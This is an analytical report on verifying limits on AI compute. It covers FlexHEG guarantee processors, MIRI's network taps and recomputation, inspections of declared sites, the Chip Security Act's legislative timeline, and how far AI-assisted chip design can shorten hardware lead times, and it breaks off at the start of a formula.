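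Even with full cooperation, an update would probably satisfy a strict treaty only briefly. In the earlier example, a country has 2 million chips, a forbidden training run needs 100,000 of them, and better algorithms cut that number by two-thirds each year. If an update reached 97% of the chips and could not be undone, the 60,000 chips without it would be too few for the forbidden run at first, but enough after about six months. Preventing the run for three years would require finding and updating 99.8% of the chips. A government with physical control of its chips might also find a way around the firmware on some of the updated ones.

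## What can be added to existing data centres

Owners can refuse a firmware update or try to defeat it, but would find it harder to get around equipment and guards that someone else has put in the building. These additions could also cover chips that were built without governance features. FlexHEG, the best-known design, would add a trusted processor to each chip or server and seal both in a box. A newer proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) relies on network taps, guards and spot checks, and requires no processor that both sides trust.

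### FlexHEG, built in or added later

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) was an early memo on the idea. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general design, which includes a monitoring chip called the guarantee processor.

In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour, all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip would pass through the guarantee processor, so the processor would not need access to the chip's internals. The developer's software would report every operation, and the processor would rerun a random sample of the operations to check that the results match. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving the processor about 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power. It would also control the encryption keys for data leaving the chip, so it could determine which other chips could read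 that data and therefore how large the cluster was.

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^26 operations. Each guarantee processor logs the operations behind its chip's data and sends the log with any data the chip passes on. The log lists each source separately, so the total does not count the same work twice when data goes back and forth. A developer could still stop at the cap, save the partly trained model and load it again as if it were new data. The processors could reject unexplained files unless an auditor had seen them three months before, so that reaching 10^27 operations in steps would take more than two years.

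Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip would give the best security but would mean waiting for a new chip. For existing servers, Petrie and Aarne think the most promising option is to replace the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Operators can already swap this card, and it can read the AI chip's memory, but it does not carry the data that chips exchange over direct links inside a rack. A device in a spare expansion slot would be easier to install, but it would sit off the main data path, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings.

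An enclosure could surround one chip, a tray of servers, a rack or a whole data centre. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around each type of chip. But they hold more parts that can fail, and technicians would have to open them more often unless they contained spare chips. A retrofit could also destroy a chip by discharging capacitors into it when somebody breaks in.

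Petrie and Aarne estimate that flexHEG could be deployed in two to four years, by retrofit or firmware update, if integration with current hardware is straightforward. If it isn't, flexHEG would have to wait for chipmakers to build it in. Work that began in January 2027 would finish between January 2029 and January 2031. On Halstead's August figures, there is about a 60% chance that the automated coder will not have arrived by the earlier date and about a 35% chance that it will not have arrived by the later one. On Alexander's figures, the chances that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will not have arrived by those dates are about 70% and 65%. In the fast case, new silicon could ship only about five months after the earlier date, so the main advantage of a retrofit is that it reaches old chips.

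The work is far behind what those dates require. Petrie and Aarne think a serious effort by outsiders would cost $10 million to $100 million, while funders gave $4 million in 2024. Their estimates for the separate pieces add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. The prototype they describe measures a chip's power use, which can help identify the type of work but does not check individual operations. Funders have also sought simpler things, such as the prototype of ping-based location checks requested in *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for proposals.

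### MIRI's system of taps and recomputation

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya advises researchers to put much less effort into chips that rival states could both trust. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Other researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon, without adding any circuits, and that even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the sabotage.

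Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor for a FlexHEG device, which could lock if the two processors disagreed. Both blocs would still have to trust the device's enclosure, which might be possible if one bloc's enclosure were placed inside the other's.

Cankaya's system avoids the problem by monitoring the cables. Installers would treat a few hundred AI chips as one unit and put a network tap, which copies traffic, on each link between the unit and the outside world. When a model answers a user, the chips exchange a lot of data inside the unit, but the question and answer are small and have to pass through a tap. Training is harder to monitor because one run can span a whole cluster. Either the unit would have to be as big as the cluster, or taps would have to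 sample the much faster traffic between chips.

The tap converts each batch of traffic into a hash, a short code that anyone with the original data can recompute but that does not reveal the data. It sends only the hashes to the verifier, such as American inspectors monitoring a Chinese site. A glass splitter in the cable gives the operator a copy of what the tap sends, so the operator can confirm that only hashes have left. The operator keeps the original traffic, or a way to reproduce it, and a record of what each part was.

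Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the site fails the check if the operator cannot produce the matching data. The data goes to an isolated group of computers in the operator's building, where each side has a computer it trusts and a third party supplies another. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, reruns the calculation and looks for forbidden activity, such as secret training or using an unapproved model. A result leaves the group only if the computers agree.

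Reruns must match the original exactly, or a cheater could hide messages in the small differences. Exact matches are difficult because AI chips round numbers, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Operators would have to record details such as software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated exact reruns on a small model, Qwen3 4B, but the software is not yet efficient.

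Guards and cameras take the place of the trusted chips used in other designs. They keep an operator from running a hidden cable around the tap or sending data by radio or through the power lines. Both sides can inspect the splitters under a microscope, since these are just fused glass fibres. Inspectors would also check a random selection of the other equipment. Tamper-evident seals would help, but Cankaya does not rely on them alone.

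The system does not have to block every hidden signal. Cankaya thinks keeping hidden channels below a few kilobits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years, but the channel could still carry the text output of one or a few AI agents.

Cankaya also argues that a verifier does not need to catch every violation, because a government that cheats on a treaty usually wants to stay in it and so has to avoid getting caught even once. If a share p of the work breaks the rules and the verifier checks n random samples, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 3,000 samples, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a site where 0.1% of the work breaks the rules, however much work the site does.

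Whether that is good enough depends on what the treaty forbids. In Cankaya's example of 200,000 GPUs handling 17 billion requests a day, 0.1% of the computation is the work of 200 GPUs, far too little for a large training run. But 0.1% of the requests is 17 million a day, which could matter a great deal if the treaty forbids helping people make biological weapons. The formula also assumes that a check always recognises a violation and that the forbidden work ran on a monitored chip.

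Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, could eventually replace the auditing computers. Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls such cryptographic methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. Proving only a sample of requests makes the computation more manageable. Cankaya calculates that if 100 GPUs produced proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model for a day without a failed proof, this would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. However, producing proofs that also reproduce the chips' rounding errors is still an unsolved problem.

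The draft requires a design that can be installed within weeks or months using existing parts. This requirement is not an estimate of when the design will be ready. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need a tap filter that removes hidden messages using fixed circuits instead of reprogrammable ones, but nobody has built one yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives only a schematic design for a related device.

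Cankaya (2026) points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the German stock exchange already uses taps on fast networks. But taps for copper cables, which connect chips over short distances, would need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start. Because there has been no full pilot yet, one to three years seems a more realistic estimate for a version that rival states would accept, though the simplest taps could come sooner.

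### Inspections and declared sites

Inspectors could do a lot before any of this equipment was ready. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have them look for chips in person and use satellite images and electricity data to find large data centres. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. The draft suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, since smelters also use a lot of power and are obvious places to hide a data centre. Inspectors could also compare sales records with the chips they find, since even a secret government programme has probably bought its chips through suppliers that kept records.

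Aarne and Petrie say existing chips would have to be registered even if every new chip had flexHEG, to stop companies or governments from stockpiling old chips at undeclared sites. Governments could then require owners to keep large numbers of chips only in declared buildings, where a few inspectors could count them regularly.

A shutdown would be the simplest rule to check. Inspectors could disconnect the power, seal the racks and leave cameras running, much as nuclear inspectors do with stored material. Some old types of seal are breakable, but Petrie and Aarne think tampering with a large fraction of a data centre's chips would be hard to hide. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let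 them reopen. He says he is not an expert, but the state of the prototypes supports his view.

A shutdown would also stop the medical, scientific and commercial work that data centres do, so governments would be reluctant to agree to one. A milder option would be to keep sites running but have inspectors disconnect the cables between groups of chips, so that no group was big enough for a forbidden run. Inspectors could also read developers' code and examine their training data, an approach discussed in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). This would work without taps, but developers would have to reveal valuable secrets, and inspectors would have no independent evidence that the code they read was the code that ran.

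### How many sites would need fitting

Taps and guards would be much easier to fit at a few large sites than at thousands of small ones. There is no public count of the sites that do most frontier training, but Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate. If growth continues at its recent rate, about 35 million H100-equivalents will be running worldwide by the end of 2026. If the five leading developers have access to 40% of that, or 14 million, and use half of it for training and research, that work would use about 7 million H100-equivalents.

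The table shows how many sites it would take to cover 80% of the compute. It gives figures for sites of 300,000 H100-equivalents, like xAI's Colossus 1, and of 100,000, roughly the estimate for Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

| Compute to cover | 80% of it (H100-equivalents) | Sites of 300,000 | Sites of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and research by the five leading developers | 5.6 million | 19 | 56 |
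| All compute used by those developers | 11.2 million | 37 | 112 |
| All AI compute in the world | 28 million | 93 | 280 |

So 20 to 60 sites would probably cover most frontier training. The number could be lower, since Colossus 2 alone would supply a fifth of the 7 million if it has reached its planned size. It could be higher if developers spread their work over many smaller buildings. A company can also move training onto chips normally used to answer users' requests, which makes the second row a safer target.

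Concentration therefore helps a great deal with inspections, but somewhat less with taps, because each site has many units. If a unit has 300 chips, the 20 to 60 sites would need taps for about 6,000 units if the average chip is worth three H100s, or about 19,000 if it is worth one. That is a large order for a device nobody has made in quantity, though small compared with the millions of chips the taps would monitor.

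Covering 80% would still leave 1.4 million H100-equivalents of training compute unmonitored, enough for 14 training runs of 100,000 chips each. Coverage would have to reach 99.7% to leave fewer than 100,000 of the world's 35 million H100-equivalents uncovered, and the last few per cent are likely to be in small sites.

Existing chips would be harder to account for in China than in the United States. Smuggled chips make up perhaps a third of China's compute. Beijing could leave these out of a declaration most easily, because American sales records would not show that they had gone to China. Satellites might find the buildings if the chips are in large data centres, but they would not show how many chips are inside.

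### Costs and weaknesses

Cost is the smallest problem. Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's external links would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data centre, and that taps on its internal links would cost 0.2–1.5%, or $20–150 million. Guards, auditing computers and staff would add to this. For flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne guess that an extra cost of 1–2% would be a significant burden in ordinary circumstances, but that this threshold might rise to 5% if regulators required the system and 20% if leaders strongly supported it.

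Access to a rival's sites is much harder to get. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recalls that in early 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections could reassure each side but also help it spy. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. AI sites may be even more sensitive than missile silos, because a visitor who got a model's weights would have a working copy of the model.

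Cankaya's design accounts for this. The auditing computers work with weights and customers' data, so even a few leaked bits could matter, and operators would have to guard the room extremely carefully. That is feasible because the room might hold only three racks. But if every declared site had its own room, secrets could leak from dozens of places. Sending the data to fewer shared rooms would reduce that number, but it would also move secrets out of the building.

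Every added device can also fail. A broken tap could interrupt a service or produce a hash that does not match, and the verifier could not tell from the mismatch alone whether the cause was cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray flipping a bit. The treaty would soon collapse if the verifier treated every mismatch as cheating, but cheaters could escape detection if it accepted every excuse. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, with tests beforehand to find out which errors are common, but leaves the details open.

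The Institute for Progress makes the more basic objection that, without security built into the chip, there are many cheap ways to defeat monitoring. This is convincing for export controls, where a chip may be in a private company's unguarded building on another continent. It is less convincing for a treaty that puts guards and cameras around the chips, because the cheap attacks generally require somebody to touch the equipment unnoticed. Until governments can have both, retrofits are therefore better suited to such a treaty and new chips to export controls.

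None of these systems covers undeclared chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* explicitly excludes them. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) reports the same gap in tools from Lucid Computing, which uses the secure areas of AI chips, and Amodo Design, which recomputes parts of a site's work. According to Free Times, RAND researchers want to add staff interviews, whistleblower protection and ordinary intelligence work, all of which could help find a hidden site.

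Aarne and Petrie accept that some small clusters would remain outside, but argue that a treaty could still govern the most powerful models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that monitoring makes small clusters less useful. Researchers at a secret site might discover a better training method, but they could not use it on the monitored chips, which would include those in all the largest data centres under most plausible rules.

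That argument gets weaker as training takes less compute, since a hidden cluster of a few thousand chips could eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. Controls at declared sites would then still help limit who has the most AI, but would do little to stop anyone from having a particular dangerous model.

Equipping the sites soon would allow more years of use before that happens. Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm, but in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* they still want the US government to speed up work on verification. Engineers can build and test most of the equipment in their own country's data centres without waiting for a treaty. Installing it in a rival's data centres requires the rival's consent, and negotiating that could take longer than making the taps.

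## How long laws and agreements take

Most published estimates measure lead time from when engineers begin work. But a chipmaker that sees no profit in a governance feature may not begin until a government requires it, so lead time also includes the time needed to pass a law, write a rule or negotiate a treaty. The Chip Security Act is a good case for measuring that time because engineers can already largely do what it would require.

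### The Chip Security Act so far

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* on 8 May 2025. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before companies could send them abroad, and a year to study stronger features. House members introduced their own version a week later. One of its sponsors, the Democratic congressman Bill Foster, told Reuters that he also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, but the bill did not require that.

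In mid-July, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) gave Commerce a year, instead of 180 days, to bring the first requirement into force. In late August, the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga drafted *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) to add the act to that year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, but the attempt failed. If it had succeeded, the first requirement would have come into force around the end of 2026, even with a one-year deadline.

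The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The full House did not vote on it separately. Huizenga proposed it in June as an amendment to the next defence bill, but the House passed that bill without comparable provisions, as Kasanmascheff (2026) notes in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office, reported that the Senate's defence bill would include the act and two other chip measures. That same week, Democrats blocked debate on the bill because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost.

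In November, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, and a smuggling investigation into Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, drew attention to Nvidia's exports. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott became the last lawmaker to approve including the three measures in the final defence package, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and the president had to sign it.

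The chip measures now look likely to pass. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and the measures are still in the bill after the stage when the White House usually asks for final changes. However, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the previous year's package. On the day of Scott's approval, the head of an advocacy group that favours stricter AI rules gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

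### The calendar after enactment

The final text was not yet public on 3 December, though Eastland's sources said the measures had changed little. The dates below come from *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version offered in June, and assume that the president signs the law on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Deadline in May 2025 text | Deadline in June 2026 text | Latest date |
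|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports on possible mechanisms | None | 210 days | End of July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes a rule | None | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | End of 2027 |
| Commerce finishes a study of stronger features | 1 year | 2 years | End of 2028 |
| Commerce may require stronger features | 2 years after the study | 2 years after the study | End of 2030 |

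The bill's first requirement would come almost 32 months after the bill's introduction. In the fast case, putting a governance feature into new silicon takes 29 months from specification to first shipment.

The last step has also become weaker. Under the 2025 text, Commerce would have had to require any stronger feature it judged appropriate, but the 2026 text only allows it to. The original also required Commerce to study how to verify what a chip is working on and how to change the way a smuggled chip functions. The June text lists neither, although Commerce could still study them under a general clause.

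These deadlines are upper limits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that some are longer than her AI timelines and wants Americans to press Commerce to finish well ahead of them. She notes that she has no legal training, but the arithmetic is simple and she reaches the same four-year worst case. Commerce might also finish late, because its export control office, BIS, is extremely short of resources, according to Transformer. The bill exempts the new rules from most court review, as US law already does for other export controls. This makes it harder for companies to delay the rules with lawsuits, but also for anyone to sue Commerce for missing a deadline.

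Even a rule issued on time might not put a feature on any chip. Commerce could accept location checks by ping, but also periodic inspections or regular confirmations from a trusted American company that its chips are all accounted for. The first requirement can use only techniques feasible on the day the bill becomes law, which rules out new silicon. The bill does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or hardware changes for location verification, and it does not apply to chips in the United States.

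That last limit severely restricts coverage. Countries other than the United States and China have roughly 18% of the world's AI compute. If the rule started at the end of 2027 and covered every chip exported to those countries afterwards, and if their compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would cover 60% of their compute by the end of 2028, or about 11% of the world's total. The rule could help a great deal against smuggling, but it would do almost nothing to verify a treaty or enforce domestic AI rules.

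Commerce could also waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if it found that they harmed American competitiveness and that plenty of foreign chips that did not meet them were available. Opponents expect such harm. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman notes that after Congress tightened controls on satellite exports in 1998, foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites with no American parts. The comparison is a fair warning about the long run, but it is less worrying before 2030 because Huawei has few AI chips to spare for customers outside China.

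### Whether the feature is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, has been the most prominent opponent on technical grounds. In a 3 March statement, SIA (2026) objected to mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". In a joint letter, CCIA and other trade associations asked Congress to have industry and NIST, the US standards agency, evaluate the technology before requiring it.

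The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replied that Nvidia had itself called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". It also objected to the associations' demand that companies validate the technology on a global scale before any law takes effect, because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it.

Foster gave MIT Technology Review a similar account of Nvidia's views in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he said that when he raised the bill's technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this," but that they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation, so the claim rests on the word of one of the bill's sponsors.

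Former congressional staff told Semafor that Nvidia had said in 2025 that locating its chips would take entirely new technology and that smugglers could easily fool it, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). One of them said a committee had spent six months correcting what Nvidia had told other offices. If that is right, the dispute over whether the feature was feasible lasted about as long as the shortest estimate for building it.

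Nvidia's actions are better evidence than any of these recollections. It decided to require Fleet Intelligence of some overseas customers, which makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, at least on its recent chips. SIA's objection also predates the version that the committee approved later in March, which lets Commerce choose inspections instead of a feature on the chip. The worry that the checks could be fooled is more serious, but it concerns how much the feature would achieve, and waiting for a better version would leave exported chips unmonitored.

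### Faster and slower routes

A company can move fastest when it already has the technology. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the sponsors of the three chip measures renewed their campaign on 9 November. Nvidia announced its new requirement three weeks later. CBS News reports that the company also promised to check customers' sites after delivery and created the post of chief compliance officer. But nothing obliges Nvidia to keep these policies once Congress loses interest, and rival chipmakers have not responded with similar promises.

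Commerce can act without Congress, because existing law gives it broad authority over chip exports. Its rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, for example, took at least four months. The Standard reports that Nvidia was warning in July that the proposal could affect its business, and officials had probably worked on the rule for some time before then. Commerce announced the restrictions on 17 November, and they took effect two days later.

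If work on a similar rule for location verification began in January 2027, the rule might therefore take effect around the middle of the year, about six months before the Chip Security Act's deadline. It could also apply more widely. Kasanmascheff writes that under the November rule, a data centre operator can need a licence to start supplying a Chinese company from chips it already has. The act's main requirement applies when somebody exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it seems to leave out chips that stay where they are.

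The next administration, or even the same one, can withdraw such rules. The Biden administration planned to limit how many chips most countries could buy, but the Trump administration dropped the plan, according to the Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. A chipmaker can comply with a short-lived rule if that only takes a software update, but it has much less reason to spend three years redesigning a processor for a rule that may be gone before the chip ships. A law would give it more reason, although the waiver in the Chip Security Act weakens that advantage.

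An agreement between the United States and China would probably take longest. Two nuclear treaties give a rough range. New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, took 21 months from the start of talks between the United States and Russia in May 2009 to its entry into force in February 2011. The treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles took six and a half years, from November 1981 to June 1988, partly because the Soviet Union walked out of the talks for more than a year. If talks on AI began in January 2027 and took as long, a treaty would enter into force between October 2028 and mid-2033.

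New START is the more hopeful comparison, but its negotiators could build on inspections that the United States and Russia had carried out since the 1990s. The United States and China have nothing similar for data centres. The 1963 test ban shows how fast leaders can finish when they want to. After years of deadlock, the final round of talks in Moscow took less than two weeks, but the negotiators managed this by leaving out the tests that would have needed inspections to verify. An agreement limiting AI training could not avoid inspections so easily, because training takes place inside buildings.

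A serious AI accident might speed up laws and agreements, and leaders could avoid the US Senate's two-thirds vote by signing a less formal agreement. Preparation would also save time. Rehman points out that the Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, and that these records could later help verify a treaty. She wants the record to be compulsory, but it would still leave out chips inside the United States, the ones Chinese inspectors would most want to count.

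### Where engineering or politics causes the delay

Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced chip would need a valid operating licence before it could connect. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the Chip Security Act would only locate a diverted chip, not disable it. If Foster introduced his bill in January 2027 and it took as long as the Chip Security Act may take, with 19 months to pass and another year to produce a rule, it would take effect around August 2029. Petrie's firmware licence could be ready in January 2028 at the earliest.

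The table compares the two kinds of delay, using the engineering estimates from earlier sections and assuming that work and negotiations both start in January 2027.

| Feature | Engineering could be ready | Legal or political basis could be ready | Likely cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks on exported chips | Now for some Nvidia chips, mid-2027 to start of 2031 for a general system | Mid-2027 by Commerce rule, end of 2027 under the act | Politics for simple checks, engineering for secure ones |
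| Firmware operating licence | January 2028 at best | August 2029 | Politics |
| New silicon for exported chips | October 2028 to July 2031 | As late as the end of 2030 | Engineering, or both in turn |
| Network taps and guards for a treaty | 2028 to 2030 | October 2028 to mid-2033 | Probably politics |

For simple inspections and shutdowns, which need little new equipment, nearly all the delay is political.

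Features that need new silicon are delayed most when engineering waits for political decisions. If a chipmaker waited for Commerce to finish its study of stronger features at the end of 2028 before starting on a new chip, the first shipment would come in mid-2031 in the fast case and mid-2033 in the slow one. The act gives Commerce until the end of 2030 to require those features, so an ordinary chip project would miss the deadline. Only a 21-month crash programme could meet it, and a single eight-month correction would make that late too. Commerce would have to choose a feature early or settle for one that companies can add without redesigning the chip.

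The dates matter most for someone with short timelines. The act's first requirement takes effect at the end of 2027, and the stronger features could come as late as the end of 2030. Between those dates, the chance that a feature would still be in time falls from about 75% to 35% on Halstead's August figures, but only to about 65% on Alexander's.

Political delays are harder to predict than engineering delays. A dispute over a war can hold up a chip bill that nobody on the committee opposed, and a few weeks of bad publicity can make a company reverse its position. Pressure can't speed up fabrication as much. If a crisis in 2029 made governments willing to act, they could require location checks within months, and operating licences too if the firmware was ready. They could get newly designed chips that year only if a chipmaker had started the design by about 2027.

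## Whether AI-assisted chip design can shorten the wait

AI already helps engineers design chips, so a government that decided late might get new chips sooner than past schedules suggest. The best evidence is a chip that its maker says took about half the usual time to design. But AI can do little to speed up manufacturing. Even if design took no time, it would still take roughly a year to get from a finished layout to working chips in a data centre.

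### What AI does at each stage

Engineers describe a chip's circuits in code, usually in Verilog or a similar language. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025) is a set of hard exercises from Nvidia for testing how well AI writes this code. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, 2026) reports how several leading models did on them. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, solved 59% of the simpler set in one attempt. On exercises meant for agents, which can run programs and correct their own work, it solved about 48%, and extra checking tools did not raise that. In most failures, the agent finished the task but produced an incorrect circuit. Newer models probably do better, but almost all of a chip's code has to be correct.

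Verification is harder for AI. In Nvidia's 2025 exercises, models were much worse at writing tests than at writing other code, but software vendors now claim large gains. Synopsys (2026), one of the main suppliers of chip design software, demonstrated an agent in July that runs verification on its own for long periods. Futurum Group's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* repeats the company's claim that the agent produces tested code up to 50 times faster. That figure is the seller's best case and is little help in estimating the schedule for a whole chip. In I-Connect007's *Cadence Launches ChipStack AI Super Agent for Next-Gen Chip Design*, an engineer at the chip company Tenstorrent reports that a rival tool reduced verification time during a three-month trial, but the trial covered only three blocks of a design. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting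 its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026) makes the smaller, more believable claim that two standard verification programs run 1.5 times as fast on Nvidia's newest general-purpose processors.

AI has saved the most time on narrow, repetitive jobs. Whenever Nvidia moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells, the tiny circuits from which engineers build larger ones. According to PC Gamer, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said this used to take eight people about ten months and now takes one GPU a night. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* explains that the AI program earns a reward for each violation of the manufacturing rules it fixes, and that its cells match or beat human-designed ones in size, speed and power.

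Eighty person-months is a small part of a chip project, though. A team of 200 working for two years would use 4,800 person-months, so the saving would be under 2% of the labour. The saving could shorten the schedule by more than 2% if other engineers had been waiting for the cells. Dally thinks AI is still a long way from designing a processor without people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*.

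The next stage, physical design, turns the circuits into a layout. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on writing scripts for the commercial tools that place components and route the wires between them. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, got 42–46% right on the first attempt. About 92% of the failures used the right command with wrong or missing settings, which better access to the tools' manuals might fix. Agents given a library of scripts and advice from senior engineers produced layouts for three small designs that met their speed targets and the manufacturing rules. Without the library, agents failed at the first steps. The largest design had about 35,000 cells and used a 28-nanometre process, which is many generations old, while an H100 has 80 billion transistors.

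Researchers have disagreed for years about using AI for one part of physical design, the placement of macros. These are large components, such as memories, that are positioned on a chip before small cells fill the gaps. Google's AlphaChip learned to place macros one at a time by reinforcement learning, a method that trains a program through rewards. It got no reward until it had placed every macro, which *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer* (2024) identifies as a reason it was hard to train. Cheng and colleagues tested the method and were unimpressed. Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had skipped pre-training, in which the program practises on other chip blocks (Google had used 20). They compared the test to judging a Go program that had never seen the game.

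That is a fair complaint about the test, but the evidence Google offered for the benefit of practice was mostly its own. Whoever was right, AlphaChip is no longer the best guide to what AI can do. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) still describes it as slow to learn and favours learning from human experts' layouts. Li and colleagues found that a small general model that could look at the layout and follow engineers' instructions matched or beat seven specialised programs at meeting speed targets on five designs.

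### Chips designed with AI

The clearest test of AI on a whole project is Jalapeño, a chip for running trained models that OpenAI designed with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) announced that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and credited its own AI models, close work between its hardware and software teams, and Broadcom's experience. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, puts the old norm at 18 months to two years in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, which would make the design 2 to 2.7 times as fast.

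Other figures suggest a smaller gain. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) puts the time from hiring the first team to tape-out in November 2025 at about 16 months. Both this and the nine-month figure can be right if the nine months began in February 2025, since OpenAI says it started using an early model, o3-mini, on the chip in early 2025. The months before that were presumably spent recruiting and deciding what to build, which a government project would also have to do.

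The estimated speed-up also depends on the norm used for comparison. *Defying Moore*, an article about the economics of AI chips, gives 18 months as the typical time from the start of coding until engineers first switch on a chip. Jalapeño's first chips were switched on in May 2026, about 15 months after February 2025. If manufacturing took six months in both cases, design took nine months instead of 12, a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

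AI was also not the only reason for the speed. Ho says the team avoided difficult techniques such as stacking circuits in layers, and that it relied on standard software for the final checks before tape-out because there is no real alternative. Shan and colleagues also point to a generous budget and an exceptional team. Nobody ran the same project without AI, so a speed-up of 1.3 to 2.7 probably overstates what AI contributed. Ho would not promise nine months again, but he expects projects to go faster with AI than without it.

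OpenAI's work with AMD is stronger evidence that AI can improve chips than that it can deliver them sooner. OpenAI says its model rewrote parts of AMD's leading GPU design and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%, which it describes as a year of progress in under five months. AMD has already put some of the changes into a design it sent for manufacturing. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* treats these figures as OpenAI's claims. Even if they are exact, a year's worth of improvement in a chip doesn't mean the chip will be ready a year earlier.

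Jalapeño also shows that much of the wait comes after tape-out. The first chips came back from the factory about six months after tape-out. In August 2026, OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production and planned to start using it by the end of the year, according to its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). That would be 13 months after tape-out, longer than the design took. Shan and colleagues expect most of the output at the end of 2027, about two years after tape-out.

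### The limit on the time saved

Suppose design and verification take D months, and fabrication, packaging and installation take R months. If AI makes design s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the wait is:

wait = D/s + R

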